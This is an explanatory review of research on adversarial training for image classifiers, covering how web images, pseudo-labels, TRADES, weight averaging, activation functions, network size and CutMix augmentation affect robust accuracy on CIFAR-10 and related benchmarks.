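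Carmon and colleagues then varied the relevance and amount of the unlabeled data. On a smaller network, robust accuracy still improved noticeably when only half of the images were relevant, and it was nearly as high with 80% relevant images as with the full selection. Completely irrelevant images gave almost no improvement but did no harm. On the full-size network, 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000. The researchers thought the benefit would probably level off near 500,000 images for their network and computing budget, but they distrusted the trend because they had not retuned training for each amount.

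DeepMind's 500,000 images made its network worse, while Stanford's 500,000 brought a large gain, so the number of images alone can't explain DeepMind's drop. The two studies used different filters, losses, batch sizes and networks. The DeepMind group tested the amount of web data again in 2020.

### Targets that change during training

Two more groups had the same idea in the spring of 2019. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the risk in the same way and proved another theorem about the Gaussian clouds. Their learner finds the line along which the unlabeled points vary most, which lies close to θ*, then uses one labeled sample to choose between the line's two directions. The proof requires on the order of d unlabeled points, far more than the √d in Uesato and colleagues' theorem.

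For neural networks, the model relabels the unlabeled images at every training step with the class to which it currently assigns the highest probability. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 labels, this raised robust accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack from 37.5% to 42.5%. Training with all 50,000 labels gave 50.0%, so the method recovered 40% of the gain from the additional labels. Training with a one-step attack gave higher clean accuracy but only 2.3% robust accuracy, the same failure that one-step training shows on labeled images.

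Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, avoided choosing a single label. For each unlabeled image they attack the network once for every possible class y and record the resulting loss J(y). Each class then gets a weight

q(y) ∝ exp( λ·J(y) )

A negative λ gives the most weight to the classes that fit best under attack, and a very large negative value amounts to choosing one class. A positive λ favours the classes that fit worst, which is cautious when the model's guesses are unreliable. Najafi and colleagues proved that the method generalises if the share of labeled data exceeds a minimum, which is low when the images alone reveal a lot about their classes. The Gaussian model has this property because it defines each class as its own cloud. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the method had lower error under attack than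 its fully supervised counterpart. It was also better than virtual adversarial training on SVHN, but on the other two datasets, which method did better depended on the attack.

| Work | Target for an unlabeled image | Unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues (UAT++) | A fixed pseudo-label and the network's current prediction | CIFAR-10 and SVHN without labels; web images |
| Carmon and colleagues | A fixed pseudo-label, with the TRADES penalty | Web images; SVHN without labels |
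| Zhai and colleagues | The network's current most likely class | MNIST and CIFAR-10 without labels |
| Najafi and colleagues | A weighted mixture of all classes | MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 without labels |

Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Najafi and colleagues added new images to CIFAR-10, and neither improved on the best robust accuracy of the time.

Fixed pseudo-labels seem to be the better choice when the first classifier is good. When Carmon and colleagues dropped the pseudo-labels from their web images and kept only the penalty on changes of prediction, robust accuracy fell from 62.5% to 56.5%. They suggested that a robust network never becomes accurate enough to provide good training targets for itself. That explanation seems hard to reconcile with DeepMind's finding that training with 23% of the pseudo-labels wrong did almost no harm. Perhaps a target that stays the same throughout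 training helps even when it is sometimes wrong, but none of the four papers tested that separately.

### When labels are very few

Pseudo-labels come from a first classifier, which is poor when trained on only a few hundred images. DeepMind addressed this weakness two years later in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which used self-supervised learning. The network first learns useful features from images alone, and labels are used only afterwards to connect those features to classes. The unlabeled images then need no pseudo-labels, so a poor first classifier's errors cannot affect the network. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) had used a similar approach. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.0 points over the best earlier robust pre-training without labels, and also helped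 when only a few labeled images were available.

Gowal and colleagues reported that DeepMind's method, BYORL, reached 77.61% robust accuracy under an ℓ2 bound of 128/255, compared with 72.91% for the best earlier method. This bound limits the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. It allows much less total change to an image than the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, so these figures are not comparable with the 56% and 59.5% above.

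## Loss, model size, weight averaging and data quantity in the 2020 study

The 2019 studies with web images differed in loss, network and image filter, so it was unclear how much each difference affected robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (October 2020), changing one factor at a time to measure its effect. They then combined the changes that helped. Their best network reached 65.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 6.35 percentage points above the previous record.

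### The baseline and the single changes

The baseline was a WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, ten times the basic width and 36 million parameters. The group trained it with standard adversarial training and ten PGD steps. One version used CIFAR-10 alone, and the other drew half of every batch from CIFAR-10 and half from the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues had selected and pseudo-labeled. A run took one and a half to two hours on 32 Google TPU cores.

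To stop before robust accuracy began to fall, the group measured it throughout training with a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 validation images and kept the weights that had the highest robust accuracy. They trained two networks per setting, picked the one that did better on the validation images, and tested it with their full suite of attacks on all 10,000 test images.

Over ten runs, the baseline averaged 50.80% robust accuracy without web images and 58.41% with them. The web images added 7.6 points, far more than any other single change.

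| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 only | With web images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of standard adversarial training | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation | +0.8 | +1.13 |
| Double the width (WRN-28-20) | +0.98 | +1.49 |
| More depth (WRN-46-10) | +1.22 | +0.99 |
| Both (WRN-46-20) | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| Sixteen attack steps instead of ten | +0.51 | +0.46 |
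| 70% web images in each batch instead of 50% | – | +0.95 |

Most of these gains are only a few times larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.25 points. The comparison also favours the changes, probably by no more than about 0.1 points, because each result comes from the better of two runs and the baseline is an average of ten.

### TRADES and weight decay

Earlier in 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had reported that standard adversarial training does as well as TRADES with early stopping. Gowal and colleagues applied early stopping to both, and TRADES still had about a point more robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower without web images and 2.6 points lower with them.

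Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found a likely reason for the disagreement. They compared the training settings of about twenty published methods and found that research groups used different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Zhang and colleagues had trained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005 for standard adversarial training. Pang and colleagues then trained a WRN-34-10 with both methods and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES reached 51.54% with a weight decay of 0.0002, slightly below the 51.93% of standard adversarial training with 0.0005. When both methods used 0.0005, TRADES was ahead at 53.80%.

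The two studies found different effects from reducing weight decay. When Pang and colleagues lowered it from 0.0005 to 0.0001, the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training fell by 5.8 points. The same change lowered the robust accuracy of DeepMind's baseline by 0.1 points without web images and 1.0 with them, though removing weight decay entirely lowered it by about 5 points in both cases. The networks and training schedules differed, so the importance of a setting may depend on the rest of the recipe. DeepMind's baseline reduced the learning rate in two sharp steps. Replacing these with a smooth cosine curve lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points without web images, more than any change to the loss or activation had raised it.

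Without web images, training the baseline against a larger perturbation worked almost as well as TRADES. Gowal and colleagues trained it against changes of up to 9.6/255 but still tested it at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 51.81%, compared with 51.91% for TRADES. With web images, TRADES led by 0.7 points.

### Which loss the attack should maximise

The attack used in training can maximise a different loss from the one the network is trained to minimise, so the group tried both standard adversarial training and TRADES with three attack losses: cross-entropy, Kullback-Leibler divergence and margin loss.

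| Method | Attack loss in training | CIFAR-10 only: 40-step PGD | CIFAR-10 only: full suite | With web images: 40-step PGD | With web images: full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 61.46% | 58.41% |
| Standard | Divergence | 50.67% | 48.53% | 59.49% | 56.89% |
| Standard | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 61.53% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 61.25% | 58.98% |
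| TRADES | Divergence | 53.85% | 51.91% | 61.11% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 61.37% | 57.82% |

With web images, standard training with the margin loss ranked first under the weaker attack but last under the full suite, a drop of 6.35 points. The same network trained with cross-entropy dropped by about 3 points. Gowal and colleagues took the larger drop as a sign of gradient masking. The margin loss works well for testing networks, as in MultiTargeted, but worked poorly for training them. TRADES reduced the problem but did not remove it. For TRADES, the best attack loss was cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 alone and the divergence with web images.

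TRADES can mask gradients too, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, changing only the random seed. One network had 24.4% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a normal gap. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Masking appeared in all ten runs when the TRADES penalty had a weight of β = 1, but in at most one run in ten with β = 6. Small batches and high learning rates made it more common. DeepMind's protocol partly protects against this. A masked network could be selected on the validation images, where the attack was plain PGD, but the full suite of attacks would then reveal the masking on the test images.

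### Averaging the weights

Training moves a network's weights in noisy steps, and the last step is not necessarily the best place to stop. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ

Here θ stands for the current weights and τ for a number just below 1. With τ = 0.995, the weights from 200 steps ago still count about 37% as much as the newest ones. Training continues from θ, and θ′ is used only for testing. Averaging adds negligible computation because it requires no further attacks or gradients.

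Gowal and colleagues reported that weight averaging gained 1.41 points without web images and 0.73 with them. Without web images, averaging helped slightly more than switching to TRADES and worked over a fairly wide range of τ, but with web images a τ of 0.999 lowered robust accuracy by 1.25 points. The averaged network also stayed near its best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs (passes through the training set), while the ordinary one peaked briefly after the second cut in the learning rate. Early stopping can easily miss such a short peak, which may account for part of the gain.

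Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed weight averaging for robustness in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* a few weeks before DeepMind's paper, which describes its effect on robustness as unstudied. They started from ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are combined by voting and which usually overfit less than a single network. Training several robust networks takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear which network the training attack should target. Attacks on each member separately are too weak against the whole ensemble, while attacks on the ensemble leave the members weak and too similar to one another. Averaging weights from different points in one training run approximates an ensemble with a single network. Unlike DeepMind, Hwang and colleagues also copied the average back into the training network after every epoch, so that later attacks targeted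 something close to the final model.

A different explanation is how sharply the loss changes when the weights move. Wu, Xia and Wang measured this in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) and found that networks with a flatter loss around their weights had a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Their method flattens the loss directly. After PGD finds the attacked images, the method takes a further gradient step, which shifts each layer's weights by up to 0.5% of their size in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. It computes the network's update at the shifted weights and then undoes the shift. The extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

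With weight perturbation, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES reached 56.17% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the public TRADES network. Some of those three points probably came from stronger weight decay, because Pang and colleagues reached 53.80% by changing little else. With web images, weight perturbation raised the robust accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 only from 59.53% to 60.05%. Weight averaging also gained less with web images, as expected if both methods reduce overfitting and the extra data had already removed some of it. Gowal and colleagues suspected that averaging has much the same effect as weight perturbation, but they did not test the two together.

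A year later, the group reported in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) that weight averaging does not prevent robust overfitting but became important when combined with augmentation. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), the effect of averaging on overfitting may depend strongly on τ and on the epoch at which averaging begins.

### Smooth activation functions

Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that this jump produces poor gradients both for finding attacks and for training the network. On ImageNet, every smooth replacement they tried raised robust accuracy by at least 5.7 points. SiLU, defined as x · sigmoid(x), raised it the most, from 33% to 42.3%.

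The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10. SiLU was the best of the six functions that Gowal and colleagues compared, but it gained only 1.13 points with web images. Without them, it gained 0.8 points according to the paper's text and 0.6 according to its detailed results. The other smooth functions did not help consistently. Softplus was slightly worse than ReLU in both settings, and GELU was slightly worse on CIFAR-10 alone but a point better with web images. The group therefore rejected the general claim that smoothness improves robustness and called ReLU a good choice overall.

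Softplus did help in Pang and colleagues' experiments, by 0.7 points under PGD on a small network and 0.5 under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10. They concluded that smoothness matters more for small networks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tuned the weight decay separately for each activation function and found that SiLU gave a meaningful improvement over ReLU under more advanced training methods. DeepMind's comparison used one fixed weight decay for all functions, which may have made some of them look worse than they are and could explain why the results differ.

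### Width and depth

Larger networks were generally more robust, and adding depth often helped more than adding width for the same amount of computation. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 both took about five hours to train, but the deeper, narrower WRN-46-15 was ahead by 0.96 points without web images and 0.66 with them. Not every increase in size helped. Widening a 34-layer network from 10 to 15 brought no gain on CIFAR-10 alone, but widening it to 20 brought 1.7 points.

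In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined what width improves by measuring clean accuracy separately from perturbation stability, the share of images for which no allowed perturbation changes the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. With the TRADES weight fixed at β = 6, widening a 34-layer network from width 1 to width 10 raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowered stability from 69.3% to 67.3%. The width-10 network was no more robust than the width-5 network.

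They then tuned β for each width. The best value rose from 9 at width 1 to 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10, where tuning increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.2% to 56.4%. A theoretical argument for very wide networks also suggests that a wider network needs a stronger penalty to keep its predictions stable, because the bound on how fast the loss can change with the input grows with the square root of the width.

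This matters for any study that tunes settings on a small network and then scales up, as DeepMind's largely did. Gowal and colleagues may have underestimated the gain from size. But the difference was not large where the two studies are comparable. With web images and a tuned penalty, Wu and colleagues gained 1.8 points under AutoAttack from doubling the width of a WRN-28-10, and DeepMind gained 1.5 with standard adversarial training.

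### How many web images to use

Adding 500,000 web images had reduced robustness for Uesato and colleagues but increased it for Carmon and colleagues. To test the effect of quantity alone, Gowal and colleagues repeated Carmon and colleagues' selection procedure with a new classifier and varied how many of its top-ranked images they used. Each larger set contained the smaller ones plus images the classifier was less sure about.

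| Web images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |
| 500,000, Carmon and colleagues' selection | 90.93% | 58.41% |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.83 points between 200,000 and 500,000 images and fell by 0.23 points between 500,000 and a million. The group attributed this to a trade-off between quantity and relevance: more images help as long as they resemble those in CIFAR-10, but lower-ranked images are less likely to. The 0.23-point drop is too small to prove a decline, since two runs of the same setting can differ by as much, but the second half million images brought no gain under these settings.

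Relevance may not be the only reason. Every network trained for 19,500 steps with 512 web images per step, so it saw each web image about 50 times with the smallest set, 20 times with the middle one and 10 times with the largest. The group's other experiments suggest that 10 times was too few. When the group filled 70% of each batch with web images instead of 50%, a labeled-to-unlabeled ratio of 3:7, robust accuracy with Carmon and colleagues' selection rose by 0.95 points to 59.36%. With the million images it rose by 1.32 points to about 60.2%, above every result in the table. The paper doesn't report this result for the new set of 500,000, so the best quantity remains open. More extreme ratios gave lower robust accuracy, 58.06% with 90% web images and 51.79% with 10%, which was barely better than with none.

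These experiments settle part of the 2019 disagreement. Half a million images from this collection are not too many for a WRN-28-10, even with fixed pseudo-labels and standard adversarial training, which is one of Uesato and colleagues' own methods. The selection of images more likely explains why adding more hurt accuracy in 2019. In that study, clean accuracy fell from 85.9% with 200,000 images to 78.3% with 500,000, as one would expect if many images were irrelevant or mislabeled, whereas in 2020 it stayed near 91% for every quantity. Changing only the classifier used to choose 500,000 images also gained 0.7 points in the 2020 study. But nobody retrained the 2020 network on the 2019 selection, so differences in training may have contributed to the earlier drop.

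### The combined recipe

For the final networks, Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging with τ = 0.995, SiLU and the much larger WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. When training with web images, they also used the 3:7 ratio and the cosine schedule, which worked slightly better than the stepped one for large networks. They tuned the recipe on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ bound and reused the settings for CIFAR-100 and for an ℓ2 bound of 128/255. The figures below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack, with the previous record in brackets.

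| Benchmark and threat model | Without web images | With web images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.20% (53.74%) | 65.88% (59.53%) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.50% (69.24%) | 80.53% (72.91%) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.03% (18.95%) | 36.88% (28.42%) |

The gains were largest on CIFAR-100, but the earlier records there came from a ResNet-18, a far smaller network. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ bound, the group also compared networks of the same size. The new recipe beat the previous records in that comparison by 3.12 points without web images and 3.27 with them, so size accounts for almost half of the 6.35-point improvement with web images.

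Without web images, Pang and colleagues' best WRN-34-20 reached 54.39%, and DeepMind's network of the same size reached 56.86%. Both groups used TRADES and the same weight decay. The most obvious differences are that DeepMind's network used weight averaging and SiLU, while Pang and colleagues' used neither.

### What data, recipe and size each contributed

The table shows how robust accuracy changes from the baseline to the best network in three steps. The last column gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under attack.

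| Network | Clean | Robust | Gain | Correct until attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | 84.9% | 50.8% | – | 34.1% |
| With 500,000 web images | 90.9% | 58.4% | +7.6 | 32.5% |
| With the improved recipe | 89.5% | 62.8% | +4.4 | 26.7% |
| With 7.4 times as many parameters (WRN-70-16) | 91.1% | 65.9% | +3.1 | 25.2% |

About half of the 15-point rise came from data, and the recipe contributed more than the larger network. These shares depend slightly on the order in which the changes are added. Without web images, the recipe and larger network together added 6.4 points to the baseline, and web images then added 8.7 points to the largest network. The data therefore helped the larger network with the better recipe somewhat more than it helped the baseline.

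The "recipe" in this table probably includes a better choice of images. The largest network reached 65.06% with Carmon and colleagues' selection and 65.87% with DeepMind's own, which the smaller network seems to have used too. The separately measured gains from TRADES, averaging, SiLU, the 3:7 ratio and the new selection add up to 4.6 points, very close to the combined gain of 4.4. Pang and colleagues had found that gains were less additive when they combined changes such as label smoothing (training towards slightly less than 100% confidence) and a smooth activation. DeepMind's closer match may be partly luck, because the final recipe also changed the learning-rate schedule, and the group did not remove the components one by one from the finished network.

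The clean accuracies are surprising given the 2019 explanation that unlabeled images mainly make a network's answers more stable. Adding web images raised clean accuracy by 6.1 points but reduced the share of images that the network classified correctly only until they were attacked by just 1.5 points. The improved recipe cut that share by almost 6 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The earlier explanation could still hold, because a network can exchange some stability for clean accuracy, and TRADES reverses part of that exchange. Still, the web images improved clean accuracy far more under attack-resistant training than under ordinary training, where Carmon and colleagues had gained only 0.4 points from them.

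A larger network helped little when data were scarce. With CIFAR-10 alone, the improved recipe reached 56.86% robust accuracy on a WRN-34-20 and 57.20% on the WRN-70-16, which has 44% more parameters. Later studies used such comparisons to derive scaling laws that predict robust accuracy from model size, data and computation.

### The limits the study found

Gowal and colleagues attributed their records to small factors that added up, and wrote that fundamentally new techniques might be needed to go further. Their results give some support to this. Even the best network misclassified 34% of test images under attack, and longer training made the baseline worse, by 0.6 points without web images and 1.4 with them. A larger network and a second half million web images also brought only small gains in the settings they tried. But they tested only adversarial training and close variants of it,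 so the study could not show whether another method would do better.

The study also had an unusually good source of extra data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the collection that supplied the web images, and few practical applications have millions of unlabeled images from the same source as their test data. The main experiments also used only small images, and the rankings may not hold for larger ones. For example, softplus was slightly harmful in DeepMind's CIFAR-10 experiments, but it belongs to a family of smooth activation functions that had all helped on ImageNet.

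## Data augmentation and robust overfitting

Without web images, the 2020 recipe reached 57.20% robust accuracy, almost nine points less than with them. The DeepMind group next tried to get more out of CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. The usual method is data augmentation, which randomly alters the images so that a network rarely sees the same one twice. Augmentation works well in ordinary training, but the more elaborate kinds had repeatedly failed to improve adversarial training. The explanation involves robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images.

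### Robust accuracy falls as training continues

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks get worse on test images when they train for longer, which ordinary networks seldom do. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then declined to 48.6%. The same decline occurred on every benchmark they tried, most severely on ImageNet.

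| Benchmark and ℓ∞ bound | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Changing the learning-rate schedule did not prevent the decline in robust accuracy. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves but a lower peak. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at the peak and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained.

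Early stopping avoids the decline by keeping the weights from the best point in training. The published TRADES result had depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Standard adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent improvements over standard adversarial training. Later experiments with weight decay showed that this conclusion was too strong for TRADES, but some of the apparent progress did come from comparing new methods with a baseline that had been trained past its best point.

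Early stopping also ends training while the network could still learn much from its training images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a ResNet-18 was robust on about 60% of its training images when its robustness on test images peaked, and on more than 80% by the end of training. Ideally, a training method would make this later learning improve robustness on new images.

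External data can reduce robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues added the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues had selected, robust test accuracy fluctuated late in training but didn't decline severely. With early stopping it reached 59.8%, compared with about 53% for the same network without web images. With external data, the DeepMind group saw no robust overfitting on a WRN-28-10. This is probably because a network can't easily memorise eleven times as many images.

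### Three studies that found no benefit

Extra images prevent robust overfitting, but altering the existing images helped little when Rice and colleagues tried two popular augmentations, Cutout and MixUp, on a ResNet-18. Both slowed the decline in robust accuracy, but the networks ended training at about 51%, below the 53.1% from early stopping alone. Combining early stopping with Cutout gave 53.3%, and with MixUp 53.7%, which is hardly an improvement. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* repeated the comparison with the same settings and got the same result.

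In their 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues tested three augmentation schemes that combine operations such as rotations, shears and colour changes. RandAugment lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points without web images and 5.9 points with them. AutoAugment and AugMix lowered it by about half a point without web images and 1.8 points with them. The group used the schemes' default settings, which other researchers had tuned mainly for ordinary training on ImageNet.

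Simple augmentation was already essential. Most CIFAR-10 recipes pad each image by four pixels on every side and take a random 32 by 32 crop, often after a random horizontal flip. In DeepMind's later experiments, a WRN-28-10 reached 42.3% robust accuracy with no augmentation and 53.7% with padding and cropping. It was unclear why more elaborate augmentation failed to improve on this.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, preprint of 2 March 2021) proposed using data augmentation to reduce robust overfitting. The preprint also covered images from generative models, and the group later split it into two papers for the NeurIPS 2021 conference. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* covers augmentation, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* covers generative models.

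### Cutout, MixUp and CutMix

Cutout covers part of an image with a square of the dataset's average colour. DeepMind's default square was 16 pixels wide, had a quarter of the image's area, and could extend past the image's edge.

MixUp blends two images and their labels:

x′ = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂,  y′ = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

MixUp blends two training images and their labels using a weight λ. With λ = 0.7, an image of a frog and an image of a truck are averaged with weights of 70% and 30%, and the label becomes 70% frog and 30% truck. MixUp draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α usually gives a λ close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates, and increasing α makes the blends more even.

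CutMix pastes a rectangular patch of one image over another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image occupies. If a patch from a truck image covers a quarter of a frog image, the label is 75% frog and 25% truck. Unlike MixUp, CutMix takes each pixel unchanged from one of the two images.

In adversarial training, the DeepMind group augmented each image before attacking it. The reverse order worked much worse because pasting a patch onto an attacked image destroys part of the adversarial perturbation.

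### Averaging snapshots that stay equally robust

The group proposed that data augmentation needs the weight averaging from the 2020 recipe, which acts like an ensemble of snapshots from one training run. An ensemble works best when its members are about equally good but make different mistakes. Under robust overfitting, each later snapshot is worse than the one before, so the average includes more and more poor snapshots. The group therefore predicted that averaging would help most when robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate drops.

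Without weight averaging, the robust accuracy of a network trained with MixUp did not decline after the learning rate drop, but its peak was clearly lower than with padding and cropping. With averaging, MixUp's robust accuracy rose throughout training and overtook that of padding and cropping, which slowly declined. CutMix also kept robust accuracy steady and gained even more from averaging. Cutout did not stop the overfitting and gained less from averaging.

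The final tests on a WRN-28-10 show how much the two techniques depend on each other. All figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack's two main attacks and MultiTargeted. The CutMix figure without averaging is calculated from a difference given in the paper.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | +7.47 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | +0.78 |
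| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | +4.97 |

Without weight averaging, CutMix was about a point worse than padding and cropping, much as the earlier studies would suggest, but with averaging it was three points better. The 2020 study had missed this because it tested elaborate augmentation and weight averaging only separately.

Varying the length of the average gave further support. A higher decay rate τ makes the average cover more snapshots. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept improving as τ increased, but with padding and cropping it peaked at τ = 0.9925 and then fell. At the group's batch size, that value averages over roughly one and a half epochs, while the default of 0.999 covers about ten. An overfitting network apparently deteriorates enough over ten epochs to make the averaged network less robust.

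Two results fit the hypothesis less well. The network with no augmentation gained the most from averaging, although one would expect it to overfit the most. And in the 2020 study, averaging helped less with web images, which prevent overfitting, than without them. Averaging probably helps in other ways too, so the hypothesis explains the difference between CutMix and pad-and-crop, but not every gain from averaging.

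### The size of the gain

All the networks below use weight averaging and no external data. Adversarial perturbations are limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Network | Padding and cropping | CutMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 60.07% | +2.93 |
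| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 72.56% | 76.12% | +3.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 74.50% | 76.66% | +2.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | +1.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% | +2.62 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 21.83% | 23.83% | +2.00 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% | +0.49 |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ bound, the WRN-28-10 trained with CutMix was slightly more robust than the much larger WRN-70-16 trained without it. CutMix also raised clean accuracy by about two points on both networks. The larger network's robust accuracy with CutMix remained 60.07% under the full AutoAttack, and the suite's gradient-free attack found no further misclassifications, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain in robustness.

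The gain on SVHN is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. The group had expected little improvement there because CutMix is poorly suited to SVHN photographs, which often show several digits. Small networks also benefited less. On a ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6.

With web images in the training set, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised that of the WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%, a new record. The group attributed this to the smaller network's lack of capacity to learn from such varied data. *AROID* (2023), which describes a method for learning augmentations during adversarial training, similarly argues that harder augmentation reduces overfitting but lowers both clean and robust accuracy if it is too hard for the network to fit. The right amount of augmentation therefore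 depends on the network. It also seems to depend on the threat model, because under the ℓ2 bound CutMix helped even the smaller network with web images, by 0.9 points.

CutMix closed only about a third of the gap between the largest networks trained with and without web images. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that augmented images stay too close to the originals. They generated 10,000 images with each of the three augmentations and used a measure of perceptual similarity to find the real image closest to each. The closest matches tended to be training images, whereas those for web images were well spread between the training and test sets. An augmented photograph of a frog still shows largely the same frog, so it gives the network little information about frogs that look different.

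### Do the snapshots really make different mistakes?

Averaging can work as an ensemble only if snapshots with the same robust accuracy fail on different images. The group compared three snapshots from one CutMix run without averaging. The snapshots had nearly the same robust accuracy, but each failed on an average of 888 of the 10,000 test images that the other two got right, roughly a fifth of its errors.

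An ensemble can't simply remove all of these errors, because an attacker can search for a change that fools the combined snapshots even where no earlier attack fooled most of them. Attacking an actual ensemble is a more direct test. The group trained two networks separately and averaged their predictions. With CutMix, the pair reached 56.35%, which was 3.82 points above a single network. With padding and cropping, the pair reached 55.69%, which was 1.25 points above the 54.44% reported for a single network. However, that single network used weight averaging, while the one in the CutMix comparison evidently did not. Measured against the 53.66% of a network without weight averaging, the padding-and-cropping pair gained 2.0 points, still less than the CutMix pair.

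Averaging weights differs from averaging predictions, but the two agree if a network's output changes linearly as its weights move from one snapshot to another. The group justified this assumption by pointing out that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, but the research behind that claim, including Qin and colleagues' work, mainly concerns changes to the image. The argument needs linearity in the weights, which the paper did not measure. Still, the averaged CutMix network reached 57.50%, more than the pair of separately trained networks, so weight averaging evidently provides much of the benefit of averaging predictions with almost no extra computation.

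### Why blending does worse than patching

MixUp prevented robust overfitting, but even with weight averaging it improved robust accuracy by only about one point over padding and cropping. Cutout gained more, although it did not prevent overfitting. Keeping the averaged snapshots equally robust is therefore not enough if each one is not robust enough on its own.

The group found that the network overfits when MixUp's α is small, because most blends are then nearly identical to an original photograph. If α is large, the blends look unlike any photograph and the network underfits, meaning it can't fit even the training data well. The best value was 0.2, which keeps most blends close to an original. Rice and colleagues had used 1.4. Cutout and CutMix, by contrast, worked best with squares 20 pixels wide, which cover up to 39% of the image, so large changes to an image are not harmful in themselves.

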